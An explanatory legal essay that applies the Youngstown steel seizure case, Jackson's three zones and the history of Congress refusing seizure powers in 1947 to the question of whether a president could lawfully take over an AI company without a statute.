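# Does Congress's refusal to grant seizure powers bar a president from taking over an AI company?

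## The steel seizure, the three zones and the argument about AI companies

A U.S. president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to take over a private company. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which lawyers usually call the steel seizure case. The Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War, partly because Congress had declined to give presidents that kind of power.

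Congress may also have refused to let presidents seize AI labs, the private companies that train the most capable AI models. It let a general power to requisition property (to take it for public use, with compensation) lapse in 1953, and the AI bills its members have written would not authorize seizure. If a refusal by Congress counted against Truman, it might also count against a president who took over an AI lab without a statute. How much it would count depends on what happened in 1952 and on the legal test that resulted.

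### Truman and the steel mills

The dispute began in late 1951 over a union contract. In December the United Steelworkers of America gave notice that its members would strike when their agreements ran out at the end of the month. Truman referred the matter to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that proposed settlements, and the workers stayed on the job without a contract for about 100 days. The board recommended a wage increase. The companies wanted a large price increase, which the administration thought would wreck its controls on inflation. On 4 April 1952 the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

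An hour and a half before the deadline, Truman told the country in his *Radio and Television Address to the American People* (1952) that it had no stockpile of the kinds of steel it needed for defense, and that a stoppage would end production of shells and bombs bound for Korea. In Executive Order 10340, dated the same day, he directed Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the mills and keep them running.

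The order's terms changed little about the companies' daily operations. Sawyer told their presidents to serve as operating managers for the United States. Managements went on collecting and paying out money in the companies' names, and could pay dividends. But the owners lost final authority over the mills, since Sawyer could set the terms of employment, overrule the managers and decide when to hand them back.

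Truman named no particular statute as his authority. The Selective Service Act of 1948 and the Defense Production Act of 1950 allowed a president to take property under certain conditions, but the government conceded that it had not met them. Its lawyers said that the steps the 1950 law required before a seizure were too slow and complicated for an emergency. They argued instead that the president had "inherent power" to act.

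Truman told Congress about the seizure twice. In his message of 9 April, he wrote that Congress might think another course wiser, but that he did not believe it needed to act immediately (Truman Library, 1952). By 21 April, the Senate was considering amendments to restrict the use of federal money to run the mills. In a letter that day, Truman conceded that Congress could reject his course and urged it to pass a constructive law of its own if it did (Truman Library, 1952). Congress took no action. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, noted this inaction in one sentence and did not treat it as consent.

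The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 30 April a federal district judge ordered Sawyer to stop holding the mills. An appeals court suspended the order the same day, so the government kept the mills while the Supreme Court took up the case. On 2 June 1952, less than eight weeks after the seizure, the justices ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Black reasoned that the power to issue the seizure order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. He added that in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have authorized such seizures. The other five justices in the majority each wrote separately, and later courts have relied most on Robert Jackson's opinion.

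### Jackson's three zones

Jackson wrote that presidential powers "are not fixed but fluctuate" depending on what Congress has done. He sorted the possible situations into three groups, but called this grouping "somewhat over-simplified."

In the first zone, the president acts with the express or implied permission of Congress, and "his authority is at its maximum" because he has his own powers plus whatever Congress can give him. A court asks whether Congress gave that permission, and then whether the federal government as a whole has the power to act. Anyone who challenges the president carries a heavy burden, and Jackson wrote that a seizure under an act of Congress would enjoy "the strongest of presumptions".

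Jackson called the second zone the "zone of twilight". Here Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it, so the president can rely only on his own powers, and a court asks whether they cover the action. The president and Congress may share authority over the subject, or it may be unclear who holds it. Jackson wrote that the answer would probably depend more on "the imperatives of events" than on abstract theory, and that inaction by Congress could in practice invite a president to go ahead.

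A president who acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress is in the third zone, where "his power is at its lowest ebb". The court takes the president's own constitutional powers and subtracts any powers Congress has over the same subject. Something remains only if the president holds an exclusive power, one that Congress cannot restrict by law.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the third zone. The government had admitted that no statute authorized it, which ruled out the first zone. The statutes then in force ruled out the zone of twilight, because Congress had covered the field with its own methods and conditions. It had provided for seizing plants that failed to fill compulsory government orders, for condemning property the government needed, and, where a strike threatened the general economy, for the procedures of the 1947 labor law. Truman had used none of these methods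 and had chosen a different one. To uphold him in the third zone, the Court would have had to find that seizing strike-bound industries was "beyond control by Congress".

Jackson therefore placed the seizure in the third zone mainly because of laws that Congress had passed. Black and Justice Felix Frankfurter gave more weight to the amendment that Congress voted down, though Jackson endorsed their account of it in a footnote. This difference matters for AI because some of the statutes Jackson relied on have since changed.

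### What would count as seizing an AI lab

Public discussion tends to use the word "nationalization", which "can obscure as much as it clarifies", according to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* in The Cairo Review. Seizure means, more narrowly, that the government takes possession or operating control of a company or its property without the owner's consent.

Truman's order is a fair template for the seizure of an AI lab. Federal officials would take possession of the offices, the data centers and the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever holds them to run it. Officials would also tell the staff which models to train, whom to serve and what to release. The chief executive might keep the job, as the steel presidents did, and answer to a cabinet secretary. The template fits an AI lab badly in two ways. First, the lab may rent its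 data centers from another company, so a seizure could take property from more than one company. Second, officials can copy the weights and leave the originals in place. Copying them without consent is still a seizure on this definition, but the lab could continue its business afterwards, while a steel company could not do so without its mill.

Several milder measures fall outside the definition. Of these, the rated order has come closest to use. It is a government order that a company must accept and fill ahead of other orders under Title I of the Defense Production Act. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, because it would not let the military use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military*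 (2026), officials spoke of using the software even if the company did not agree.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that Title I of the Act lets the president move the government to the front of the queue for an existing product, which is well established. It also lets the president compel a company to accept contracts and allocate its services, which is largely untested. Neither power works like a seizure, because the company keeps its property and management and gets paid. Business Today (2026) noted that the Act does not typically permit the government to seize companies.

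The boundary is less clear when the order covers how the product is made. Rozenshtein thinks that if the government demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety restrictions, the retrained model would look much more like a new product, which the Act does not clearly let the government demand. The law firm Jones Walker says that forcing a company to sell its AI without the controls it built in raises constitutional questions under *Youngstown*. An official who tells a lab's engineers what to train has some of the control that Sawyer had over the mills, whatever the legal form. The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so no court had to rule on such an order. The Act remained in use, and CBS News reported in October 2026, in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, that the administration was turning to it to raise fuel output.

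A licensing rule is easier to classify. A lab would need a government permit to train or release certain models, but it would still own and run everything it has. A president might lack authority for such a rule too, but the dispute would be about regulation rather than seizure.

Buying a stake is also not a seizure, so long as the owners agree to sell. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported that President Donald Trump had said the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. By November, Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, counted federal stakes in 40 companies and described them as bids for control. The owners' consent separates such a purchase from a taking, but that consent can be less than fully voluntary when the government can also threaten them with a compulsory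 order.

### The argument in five premises

With those terms fixed, the argument against a takeover runs as follows.

1. Jackson's scheme governs. Courts decide disputes of this kind by asking which of his three zones the president's action falls in.
2. A refusal by Congress can express its will. If Congress considers a power and votes it down, or deliberately leaves it out of a law, a president who uses that power anyway acts against the will of Congress, even though no statute forbids it in so many words.
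3. Congress has refused or withheld the power to seize companies such as AI labs, by letting the requisition power lapse in 1953 and by writing AI bills that stop short of seizure.
4. A takeover of an AI lab without a statute would be incompatible with that will.
5. No exclusive presidential power rescues the takeover.

A president who seized an AI lab without a statute authorizing it would therefore be in the third zone, as Truman was, and a court should hold the seizure unlawful.

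The first premise is the safest, because the Supreme Court has since adopted Jackson's three categories, though he wrote only for himself in a concurring opinion, which does not bind later courts. The legal scholar Louis Fisher describes how the Court set out and applied the categories in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), a dispute about passports. The Robert H. Jackson Center, in *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion*, says that dozens of cases on executive authority have cited the framework.

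The third premise raises most of the difficulty. In 1947 Congress debated a proposal for seizure and voted it down. A lapse is different because a power can expire without anyone voting against it, and a bill may omit seizure only because nobody thought of it. If Congress was silent rather than opposed, the takeover moves into the zone of twilight.

The fourth premise depends on the details of the takeover. Truman's lawyers cited Franklin Roosevelt's 1941 seizure of a North American Aviation plant. Jackson answered that the company had direct and binding contracts to supply the government, and that Congress had expressly authorized the seizure of plants that refused government orders. Nobody claimed such contracts in the steel case. An AI lab may well have them, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon in early 2026.

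To defend seizing an AI company, a president would probably point to his role as commander in chief. Justice Jackson was willing to read that role broadly when the president turns force "against the outside world". He would not extend it to seizing domestic property to supply the armed forces, because the Constitution leaves their supply to Congress. A president who seized a lab to keep its weights from foreign spies would have a better claim than Truman, who seized the steel mills over a wage dispute. But that president would still have to show that Congress could not legislate on the matter, which is hard to believe when the property belongs to a domestic company.

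### Why the zone matters in court

Suppose the president says that a foreign intelligence service is days away from stealing an AI lab's model weights. In the zone of twilight, that emergency could decide the case, because judges there consider events and the lack of any contrary instruction from Congress. In the third zone, it helps the president only if it is tied to an exclusive presidential power. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President’s Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* makes the same distinction and adds that the Court has been less clear about how judges should proceed when Congress has been silent.

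Presidents have rarely won in the third zone. The best-known victory came in *Zivotofsky*. Congress had passed a law that let American citizens born in Jerusalem list Israel as their birthplace on their passports, and the executive branch declined to follow it. According to Lawfare's *Summary of the Court’s Opinion This Morning in Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, the executive admitted that it was in the third zone but won because the Court agreed that only the president has the power to recognize foreign states.

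Ibrahim (2017), in *The Dangers of Zivotofsky II*, called this the first time the Court had upheld executive action that Congress had prohibited. *Decisionmaking at the Lowest Ebb* (2017) limits the claim to statutes on foreign relations, and the narrower claim seems safer. Jackson had cited *Myers v. United States* (1926) as affirming an exclusive presidential power to remove officials in executive agencies. Recognizing governments and dismissing subordinates are both very different from taking possession of a private company.

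A president could lose even if the seizure fell outside the third zone. Black's opinion for the Court does not use the zones. Under his reasoning, a seizure with no basis in a statute or the Constitution is unlawful whether or not Congress refused to grant seizure powers. But Frankfurter, who joined that opinion, expressly left open what powers the president would have had without any legislation on the subject, and whether a short seizure might be lawful if it ended automatically unless Congress approved it. Lawyers defending the takeover of an AI lab would probably begin with those two questions.

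## How Congress's refusal in 1947 counted against Truman

Frankfurter could leave those two questions open because Congress had dealt with the subject only five years before the steel seizure. When it rewrote federal labor law in 1947, it considered letting presidents seize plants to stop strikes and decided not to. The Supreme Court justices disagreed about how much that refusal proved. Black gave it one paragraph, Frankfurter treated it as equal to a written ban, and Chief Justice Fred Vinson, in dissent, thought it did not govern a defense dispute in 1952.

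### What Congress rejected and what it enacted

The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 gave presidents a power much like the one Truman claimed, allowing them to seize plants during the Second World War. Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities on 31 December 1946, which ended the power to seize more plants. The power to operate plants already seized expired six months later.

Frankfurter thought this lapse mattered because it made Congress consider seizure soon after telephone and coal strikes had shown members what a national stoppage could look like. But the justices treated what Congress did next, not the lapse itself, as the refusal.

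In the House, an amendment to the labor bill would have let the president seize any industry where production was about to fall, if he had to do so "to preserve and protect the public health and security". After debate, the House rejected it by more than three to one, according to Frankfurter, who gave neither the exact count nor the sponsor's name. The House refused this power even though it badly wanted fewer strikes. Time magazine called the bill a "stunning strike-curb" and reported that the House passed it by 308 votes to 107, with 93 Democrats joining the Republicans.

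The Senate labor committee had considered a general seizure power too, but its chairman, Robert Taft, explained on the floor that he thought including one in the bill would spoil collective bargaining. If seizure were always available, whichever side expected better terms from the government would stop bargaining in good faith and wait for it. Taft said Congress could pass an emergency act authorizing seizure in a general strike. He had thought of drafting one that would let the government take plants, trucks and union treasuries, as he said the British had done in 1926, but he was unwilling to enact it before such an emergency arose. Another member of the committee, H. Alexander Smith, told the Senate that the bill contained no provision for the government to take over property or run plants. He hoped its procedure would work in 99 cases out of 100 and left the remaining case to Congress.

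That procedure became part of the *Labor Management Relations Act* (1947), usually called the Taft-Hartley Act. It applied when a president believed that a strike across all or much of an industry would endanger the national health or safety. He first appointed a board of inquiry. Once the board reported, he could have the attorney general ask a federal court to forbid the strike. The injunction could last about 80 days: 60 for further bargaining, 15 for a secret ballot on the employer's last offer, and five to certify the result. Then the injunction ended and the workers were free to strike. The president's last step was to send Congress a full report with any recommendations.

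When Truman vetoed the bill, he complained that this last step would oblige a president to hand the whole problem to Congress, and that this was a very poor way to discourage critical strikes. Congress overrode the veto, with the House voting 331 to 83 on 20 June 1947, according to *Key Vote 80th Congress > House > Vote 49* in Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Frankfurter later quoted the veto message to show that the act's opponents had understood it as its supporters did. The message was awkward evidence for the government because Truman, who seized the mills in 1952, had himself described the act as leaving him nothing to do but go to Congress.

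### Black and Frankfurter

Black brought up the refusal while looking for a statute that might authorize the seizure. He found none, and added that Congress had not merely failed to authorize seizure as a way of settling labor disputes but had "refused to adopt" it. He cited the House debate, Taft's reason about collective bargaining, and the milder methods Congress had chosen. He did not return to 1947 when he turned to the Constitution. In Black's argument, the refusal makes it harder to find an implied grant of power in some other statute. His constitutional conclusion, that the president was making law and only Congress may do that, does not depend on the refusal.

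Frankfurter's opinion relies heavily on Congress's refusal in 1947. He first noted that since 1916 Congress had passed at least 16 statutes allowing the executive to seize production, transport, communications or storage facilities, and had put limits on every one. Some applied only in wartime or when war was imminent. Some required that the owner had refused a government order or that negotiations had failed. One ended the government's operation of a plant 60 days after the plant was productive again. Congress had usually specified how owners would be paid. Frankfurter concluded that Congress considered seizure too drastic a power to grant without conditions, and in 1947 it had declined to grant even a limited version.

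Frankfurter then had to explain why declining to grant a power should restrict anybody. He thought no one could dispute that Truman would have had no power to issue his order if the act had explicitly barred the president from seizing plants. He argued that Congress had done the equivalent by expressing its will to withhold the power "as though it had said so in so many words". The text contained no ban, but the committee report, the floor statements and the rejected amendment all indicated that Congress meant to withhold the power, and only a year earlier the Court had treated the legislative history of these same sections as part of the act. He thought it would have been clumsy drafting, "almost offensive gaucherie", to spell the restriction out. He paraphrased the act as "You may not seize", followed by an instruction to report to Congress and ask for the power if a particular case needed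 it.

Frankfurter accepted that courts sometimes fill in what Congress would have written about a situation it never addressed. But he argued that they cannot read a power into a statute after Congress has considered that very power and withheld it. His argument therefore needs proof that Congress considered seizure, and the 1947 debate provides plenty.

### Burton, Clark and Douglas

Harold Burton reached the same result but relied less on history. He thought the most significant feature of Taft-Hartley was "its omission of authority to seize". Congress had reserved the decision about when to allow a seizure, and Truman had taken that decision for himself. Burton contrasted this with an emergency in which Congress "takes no action and outlines no governmental policy". He left open what a president could do about an imminent invasion or threatened attack, which he said the Court did not face.

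Tom Clark agreed with the outcome but did not join Black's opinion. He took a much broader view of presidential power, believing that the Constitution gives a president "extensive authority" in a grave national emergency. He decided against Truman because of a rule he drew from *Little v. Barreme*, an 1804 case about a ship called the *Flying Fish*. Congress had authorized the seizure of American vessels sailing to French ports. The president's instructions went further, and the navy seized the *Flying Fish* as it sailed from a French port. Chief Justice John Marshall thought the president might well have had the power to order such seizures if Congress had passed no law. But because Congress had authorized the seizure of ships sailing to French ports, Marshall concluded that it had meant to exclude ships sailing from them. The president's instructions therefore did not excuse what would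 otherwise have been a plain trespass.

Clark generalized from this that the president must follow any procedures Congress has laid down for the type of crisis at hand. If Congress has laid down none, the president's power depends on how grave the situation is. Clark found three sets of procedures relevant to the steel strike, in the Defense Production Act, Taft-Hartley and the Selective Service Act of 1948. Truman had used only mediation under the Defense Production Act, which carried no power to seize the mills. Clark mentioned the rejected amendment while describing Taft-Hartley, but his rule doesn't depend on it, because he looked mainly at what Congress had enacted.

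William O. Douglas joined Black's opinion but did not use the 1947 vote in his own. He argued that a seizure is a taking, for which the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, and that only Congress can raise the revenue to pay it. Therefore only Congress can authorize a seizure or make one lawful afterwards. On that reasoning, Truman would still have lost if the House had voted the other way but no law had resulted.

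### Jackson's step into the third zone

Jackson placed Truman's action outside the zone of twilight because Congress had covered the seizure of private property with "three statutory policies inconsistent with this seizure".

He sorted the three by purpose. Two of them were for occasions when the government needed supplies for itself:

- Under section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president could place a compulsory order for military goods with a plant. If the owner refused or failed to fill it in time, he could take possession of the plant at once.
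- Under section 201 of the Defense Production Act, he could condemn property, including the temporary use of a factory. Condemnation is a legal proceeding in which the government takes property and pays for it.

The third policy, for protecting the general economy, was the Taft-Hartley procedure. The preamble to Truman's order cited weapons for the troops and steel for the atomic energy program, and also the economy on which military strength depended. Statutes provided ways to pursue both purposes, but the government had not placed compulsory orders with the seized plants under the 1948 act, started condemnation proceedings or asked for a Taft-Hartley injunction.

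Two of these laws allow the government to take a factory, but a seizure is "inconsistent" with them if it does not meet their conditions. Congress let the president take a plant after its owner had failed to fill an order. If he could also take it without placing an order, the condition would protect nobody. The condition was not hard to meet. Clark pointed out that in September 1918 the government had served a compulsory order on a Pennsylvania stamping company and seized its plant the same day. The government's lawyers never explained why it could not have done something similar with steel.

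It takes more argument to show that the seizure conflicted with Taft-Hartley, because the act's emergency provisions contain no seizure power that Truman could have exceeded. They provide for an injunction, a ballot and a report. A president could argue that seizing the mills after those steps had failed would add to the scheme without contradicting it. The reply is that Congress had considered adding seizure and chosen not to, which a judge would have to establish from the debates. Jackson did not go through them. He wrote in a footnote that the Court's opinion, supplemented by those of Frankfurter and Burton, had fully covered the act's "analysis, history and application", and that he concurred in them. He therefore relied on his colleagues' account of the refusal to support one of three statutory policies.

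Jackson's classification was stronger than Frankfurter's in 1952. A reader who gave the failed amendment no weight could still agree with Jackson that Congress had covered the field, because the other two policies he cited were in the text of statutes. Without those statutes, the classification would depend on Taft-Hartley and on how much a judge was willing to read into a failed amendment.

The outcome may well have depended on what Congress had done. Black and Douglas would have ruled against Truman even if Congress had never addressed the subject. Jackson probably would have too, since he was "quite unimpressed" by the claim that presidents need emergency powers without a statute. The three dissenters would have upheld the seizure. The other three votes are uncertain. Frankfurter declined to say what he would have done without legislation, Burton distinguished the case from one in which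 Congress had no policy, and Clark would have weighed the gravity of the crisis. So nobody can say with confidence that Truman would have lost in the "zone of twilight," where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.

### Vinson's dissent and the replies

Vinson, joined by Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, first argued that no provision of Taft-Hartley prohibited seizure, and the steel companies did not claim that one did. The companies also admitted that the act's emergency procedure was not mandatory. On this view, Congress had created a procedure that Truman was free not to use.

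The best point in Vinson's dissent was that Taft-Hartley was a peacetime law and Congress had legislated again after 1947. In 1950, with American troops in Korea, Congress put a separate title on labor disputes "affecting national defense" into the Defense Production Act, and Truman later gave such disputes to the Wage Stabilization Board. A House amendment in 1951 would have taken that work away from the board. Its sponsor compared the board to the War Labor Board of the Second World War and reminded members that seizures had followed when people disobeyed the earlier board's orders. The House rejected the amendment by 217 to 113. Vinson concluded that Congress could not have meant Taft-Hartley to be the only procedure for a defense dispute. Truman had sent the steel dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, without objection from the companies at the time, and the union had put off its strike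 for 99 days, longer than a Taft-Hartley injunction could have delayed it.

Frankfurter answered with the drafting history of the 1950 act. The wartime law of 1943 had set up a labor board in one section and given the president the power to seize plants in another. In 1950 Congress allowed for a similar board but included no seizure power, an omission he thought "too obvious not to have been conscious". The Senate's draft would have let the president take whatever action he considered appropriate to settle labor disputes affecting defense. House and Senate negotiators replaced that with action agreed on by labor, industry and the public. Senator Irving Ives said in the debate that Congress expected to take only short recesses during the emergency, so it could legislate if a serious stoppage threatened. The 1951 vote concerned a board that could only recommend terms, and no one had asked Congress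 to approve seizing plants to enforce them.

Frankfurter has the stronger argument on seizure. Vinson was probably right that Truman did not have to try a Taft-Hartley injunction first, but that only means Truman had exhausted a permitted procedure. As Burton observed, neither that procedure nor Taft-Hartley's authorized seizing the mills, so exhausting one or both could not give Truman that authority.

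Vinson also argued from history that Congress had long accepted seizures without a statute. Some of his examples cast doubt on what a failed amendment means, because members may vote against granting a power that they believe the president already has. After Roosevelt seized the North American plant in 1941, Senator Tom Connally proposed to authorize the seizure of plants where stoppages hurt the defense effort. The Senate passed the measure, but the House rejected it. Several representatives opposed it as unnecessary, saying the president already had the power. Roosevelt seized two more plants before Pearl Harbor. In 1943 the House passed its own version of the War Labor Disputes bill by 233 to 141, as Voteview's *Key Vote 78th Congress > House > Vote 47* records. That version did not grant a power of seizure, but it regulated plants that the government had seized under a statute "or otherwise".

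This is a good reason to check why Congress voted as it did before relying on the vote. But the 1947 statements the justices quoted are hard to reconcile with such a reading. Taft and Smith described a power Congress was withholding until an emergency arose. In his veto message, Truman complained about having to go to Congress. None of the three suggested that a president could seize the plants anyway.

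Frankfurter was also unpersuaded by the record of earlier seizures. He agreed that a long, unbroken practice, known to Congress and never questioned, can help show what powers a president has. His example was *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), in which the Court upheld a president's withdrawal of public land from sale after presidents had made such withdrawals 252 times in 80 years. Of Roosevelt's 12 seizures before the 1943 act, three had a basis in existing law and six came after Congress had recognized a state of war. That left three comparable cases, all between June and December 1941.

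Vinson read *Midwest Oil* differently. Congress had expressly opened those lands to buyers, yet the Court let President Taft close them while Congress considered new legislation. Vinson argued that Truman had acted in the same spirit. Truman had kept Congress's military supply and price control programs going, reported to Congress the next morning, and promised to abide by its decision. On this view, his readiness to obey Congress made it hard to see the seizure as defiance. Vinson compared it to a court order that preserves the status quo until a case is heard.

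Frankfurter wrote in a footnote that Truman's two messages "clearly" did not satisfy the requirement of the 1947 act. Under that act, no seizure could begin until both houses passed a law allowing it, whereas Truman's seizure had already begun and would continue until both houses passed a law against it, which he could veto. His promise to respect the wishes of Congress was worth something politically, but his approach moved the burden of legislating from the president's supporters to his opponents. Truman's order could have moved the burden back by having the seizure expire unless Congress approved it, but it had no such term.

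### What made the refusal strong evidence

No justice set out a test for when a refusal by Congress counts as its will. But the opinions point to five features that made the 1947 evidence persuasive, and other refusals, including any that concern AI companies, can be measured against them.

1. **A specific proposal.** Members voted on the seizure of industries by the president to prevent dangerous stoppages. A court did not have to guess whether they had seizure in mind.
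2. **A recorded vote.** The House rejected the amendment after a debate printed in the *Congressional Record*, by a margin too wide to put down to confusion or absent members. The vote covered one chamber only, and the Senate's side of the story comes from the labor committee and the floor debate.
3. **An enacted alternative.** Congress gave presidents the injunction and the report to Congress instead, over Truman's veto. This is probably the most important of the five, since it ties the refusal to a statute. A failed amendment by itself has never become law, while Taft-Hartley had, and both Burton and Clark built their opinions on the procedures Congress had enacted.
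4. **Recent events.** The members who voted had just lived through major strikes and years of wartime seizures, so they knew what they were giving up. By 1952 this was also the weakest point, because the Korean War had begun in between. Frankfurter had to show that Congress had not changed its mind.
5. **The same subject.** Taft-Hartley was written for a strike that shut down an entire industry and endangered the country. Burton remarked on how accurately its wording described the steel dispute. Truman's lawyers could point to a larger emergency than Congress had pictured in 1947, but they could not say that it had been thinking about something else.

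## Whether failing to grant a power is the same as forbidding it

Few refusals have all five of those features. Congress leaves most powers ungranted without voting on them, and sometimes without considering them. The argument about AI labs depends on evidence that Congress meant to withhold the power to seize them, and some ways of leaving out a power are much better evidence of that than others.

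### From silence to an express ban

Congress can fail to grant a power in at least seven ways, listed here roughly from the weakest evidence of its intent to the strongest.

1. Silence. Congress has never considered the power. The constitutional scholar Tribe (1982), in *Toward a Syntax of the Unsaid*, describes how the justices in *Leisy v. Hardin* (1890) split over Congress's silence about liquor shipped between states. The majority took it to mean that Congress wanted the trade free of state bans, and the dissenters took it to mean that Congress was content with the bans.
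2. A bill that dies in committee. A few members propose something and the rest never vote on it. After the Internal Revenue Service stopped granting tax exemptions to racially discriminatory private schools in 1970, members introduced 13 bills to reverse the policy, and none got out of committee. Those bills would have removed a power rather than granted one, but the difficulty is the same, since nobody can tell what the other members thought.
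3. A lapse. A power that Congress once granted ends on its expiry date. In March 2020 the FBI lost a broad power to obtain business records under section 215 of the Patriot Act. Both chambers voted that spring to renew it, but they passed different versions and never agreed on one.
4. Repeal. Congress passes a law to take the power back. In January 1971 it repealed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which had authorized force in Vietnam. President Nixon signed the repeal and went on fighting, on his own authority as commander in chief.
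5. An amendment voted down. Members have the power in front of them and turn it down. While writing the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress rejected language that would have treated the disposal of nuclear waste as a solved problem for legal purposes. The Supreme Court then refused to read the act as if the language were there.
6. A conditional grant. Congress gives the power and attaches terms. Morrison (2013), in *The Sounds of Silence*, cites the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. A president who wants to cancel spending can propose it to Congress, but must release the money unless Congress passes a bill agreeing within 45 days.
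7. An express ban. The Non-Detention Act of 1971 says that the United States may not imprison or detain a citizen "except pursuant to an Act of Congress".

This order ranks evidence of what Congress wanted. A ranking by legal force would look different, because a repeal is a law and a vote against an amendment has no legal force of its own. A rejected amendment ranks above a repeal here because members who vote on a specific power at least know what they are turning down, whereas Congress may repeal a statute merely to tidy up. Particular cases can rank higher or lower. For example, a repeal counts for more if the debate shows that members wanted the activity itself to stop.

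The history of the Non-Detention Act suggests that Congress sees a difference between withdrawing a power and forbidding its use. Members set out to repeal a 1950 law that let the government detain suspected spies and saboteurs in an emergency. A House committee worried that even after repeal, the president might detain citizens on his own authority, so Congress also banned such detention.

Morrison observes that Congress tells the executive what it must or may do, and on what conditions, but almost never states what the executive may not do. Frankfurter made the same point about drafting in the steel case. A court that insisted on an express ban would seldom find one, so most disputes about the will of Congress depend on weaker evidence.

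### Why judges distrust failed bills

A bill becomes law only if both chambers pass it and the president either signs it or leaves it unsigned for ten days while Congress is in session, or if two-thirds of each chamber override his veto. The leading case on how strictly this applies is the Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration law let the attorney general suspend a person's deportation and let either chamber of Congress cancel the suspension on its own. The House cancelled the suspension of Jagdish Chadha's deportation. The Court struck down the chambers' power to do this because the House had changed Chadha's legal rights without the Senate or the president.

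Morrison, who had been Chadha's lawyer, thinks the ruling undermines much of the reasoning in the steel case. If a vote by one chamber has no legal effect, he argues, neither can a failure to act. He also points out that if failing to act did have legal effect, members could restrict a president by having a colleague introduce a bill granting the power and then making sure it lost. That would take far less effort than passing a ban, which the president could veto.

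Failed bills are also hard to interpret. According to Morrison, members of Congress may have more pressing business, agree that there is a problem but not on the remedy, or doubt that they could override a veto. He adds that most people care more about ends than means, so a member who likes what a president did will seldom object that the president lacked the authority to do it. Some members vote against granting a power because they think the president already has it, as several did when the House rejected the plant-seizure measure of 1941.

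The best-known warning comes from the Supreme Court's *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990), which concerned a federal agency's decision to hand pension plans back to a bankrupt steelmaker. The Court called a failed proposal a "particularly dangerous ground on which to rest an interpretation of a prior statute". The words "prior statute" matter because the justices were objecting to using a later Congress's inaction as evidence of what an earlier Congress had meant. Eichensehr notes in *The Youngstown Canon* (2021) that the Court repeated the warning in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the case on whether a 1964 civil rights law protects gay and transgender employees.

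The Court applied the warning against the government in *Solid Waste Agency v. Army Corps of Engineers*. The Corps claimed that its power over "navigable waters" reached isolated ponds used by migratory birds. To show that Congress agreed, its lawyers cited a failed 1977 House bill that would have defined the term more narrowly. The Supreme Court (2001) answered that a bill can be "proposed or rejected for any number of reasons". It would infer that Congress had accepted an agency's reading only with "extreme care". It added that the Corps had not yet adopted its rule about migratory birds when the bill failed.

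Both sides of a dispute can often find a failed bill to cite. Tribe (2016) gives an example in *Transcending the Youngstown Triptych*, from President Obama's programs to defer the deportation of certain immigrants. The law professors Robert Delahunty and John Yoo argued that Obama was in the third zone because Congress had failed to enact the DREAM Act, which offered some of the same people a path to citizenship. Obama's lawyers told the Supreme Court that Congress had also failed to pass several bills that would have blocked the programs. Tribe thinks both sides make the same mistake, since none of these bills became law.

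### When the Court has relied on them anyway

The Supreme Court still sometimes uses failed bills to interpret statutes. Eichensehr describes a "rejected proposal rule", under which judges are reluctant to give a statute a meaning that Congress, or even one of its committees, considered and rejected.

In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), the Court upheld the tax policy on discriminatory schools. It said that courts are ordinarily "slow to attribute significance to the failure of Congress to act" on a bill, but it thought the 13 failed bills added support for the policy because Congress had shown a "prolonged and acute awareness" of the issue. The stronger evidence was that Congress had amended the same section of the tax code several times in those years without disturbing the policy, and in 1976 had denied exemptions to social clubs that discriminated by race.

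*FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) is closer to the question about AI labs, because the executive was claiming a power that Congress had declined to give it. The Food and Drug Administration decided in 1996 that it could regulate tobacco. The Court disagreed. Its opinion recounts Congress's failure to pass bills granting that authority, but the justices said expressly that they were not relying on those failures. They relied on six statutes about tobacco and health that Congress had passed since 1965 on the understanding that the agency had no such power.

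*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) went further in relying on failed bills. The Environmental Protection Agency had tried to move electricity generation away from coal. Under what is known as the major questions doctrine, the Court required clear authorization from Congress for a decision of such economic and political importance, and it found none. As further evidence, the Court said the plan resembled carbon-trading schemes that Congress had repeatedly rejected. "Rejected" overstates what happened to the best-known of those bills, which passed the House in 2009 but never got a vote in the Senate. That would put it near the bottom of the ranking above.

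*The Major Questions Doctrine and Post-Enactment Legislative History* (2026) criticizes courts for using failed bills to interpret earlier statutes. It argues that a failed bill can take a power away from the executive but can never give it one. It also warns that presidents will stop asking Congress for authority if a failed request counts against them later. A president who thought he might need to seize an AI lab would then have a reason not to ask Congress for the power.

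All three cases lend some support to the argument about AI labs, but the failed bills alone did not decide any of them. In the first two, Congress had also passed laws on the same subject. In the third, the agency needed clear authorization and would probably have lost even without the bills.

### What a refusal has to prove against a president

Someone defending the argument could reply that *LTV* and *Solid Waste Agency* addressed a different question. In those cases a statute gave an agency some power, and the dispute was about how far that power reached. A president who seizes a company without a statute has no text to interpret broadly, so he has to show where his authority comes from. Congress's refusal then only has to defeat the claim that Congress left the matter open. It doesn't have to forbid the seizure or settle what an older statute means.

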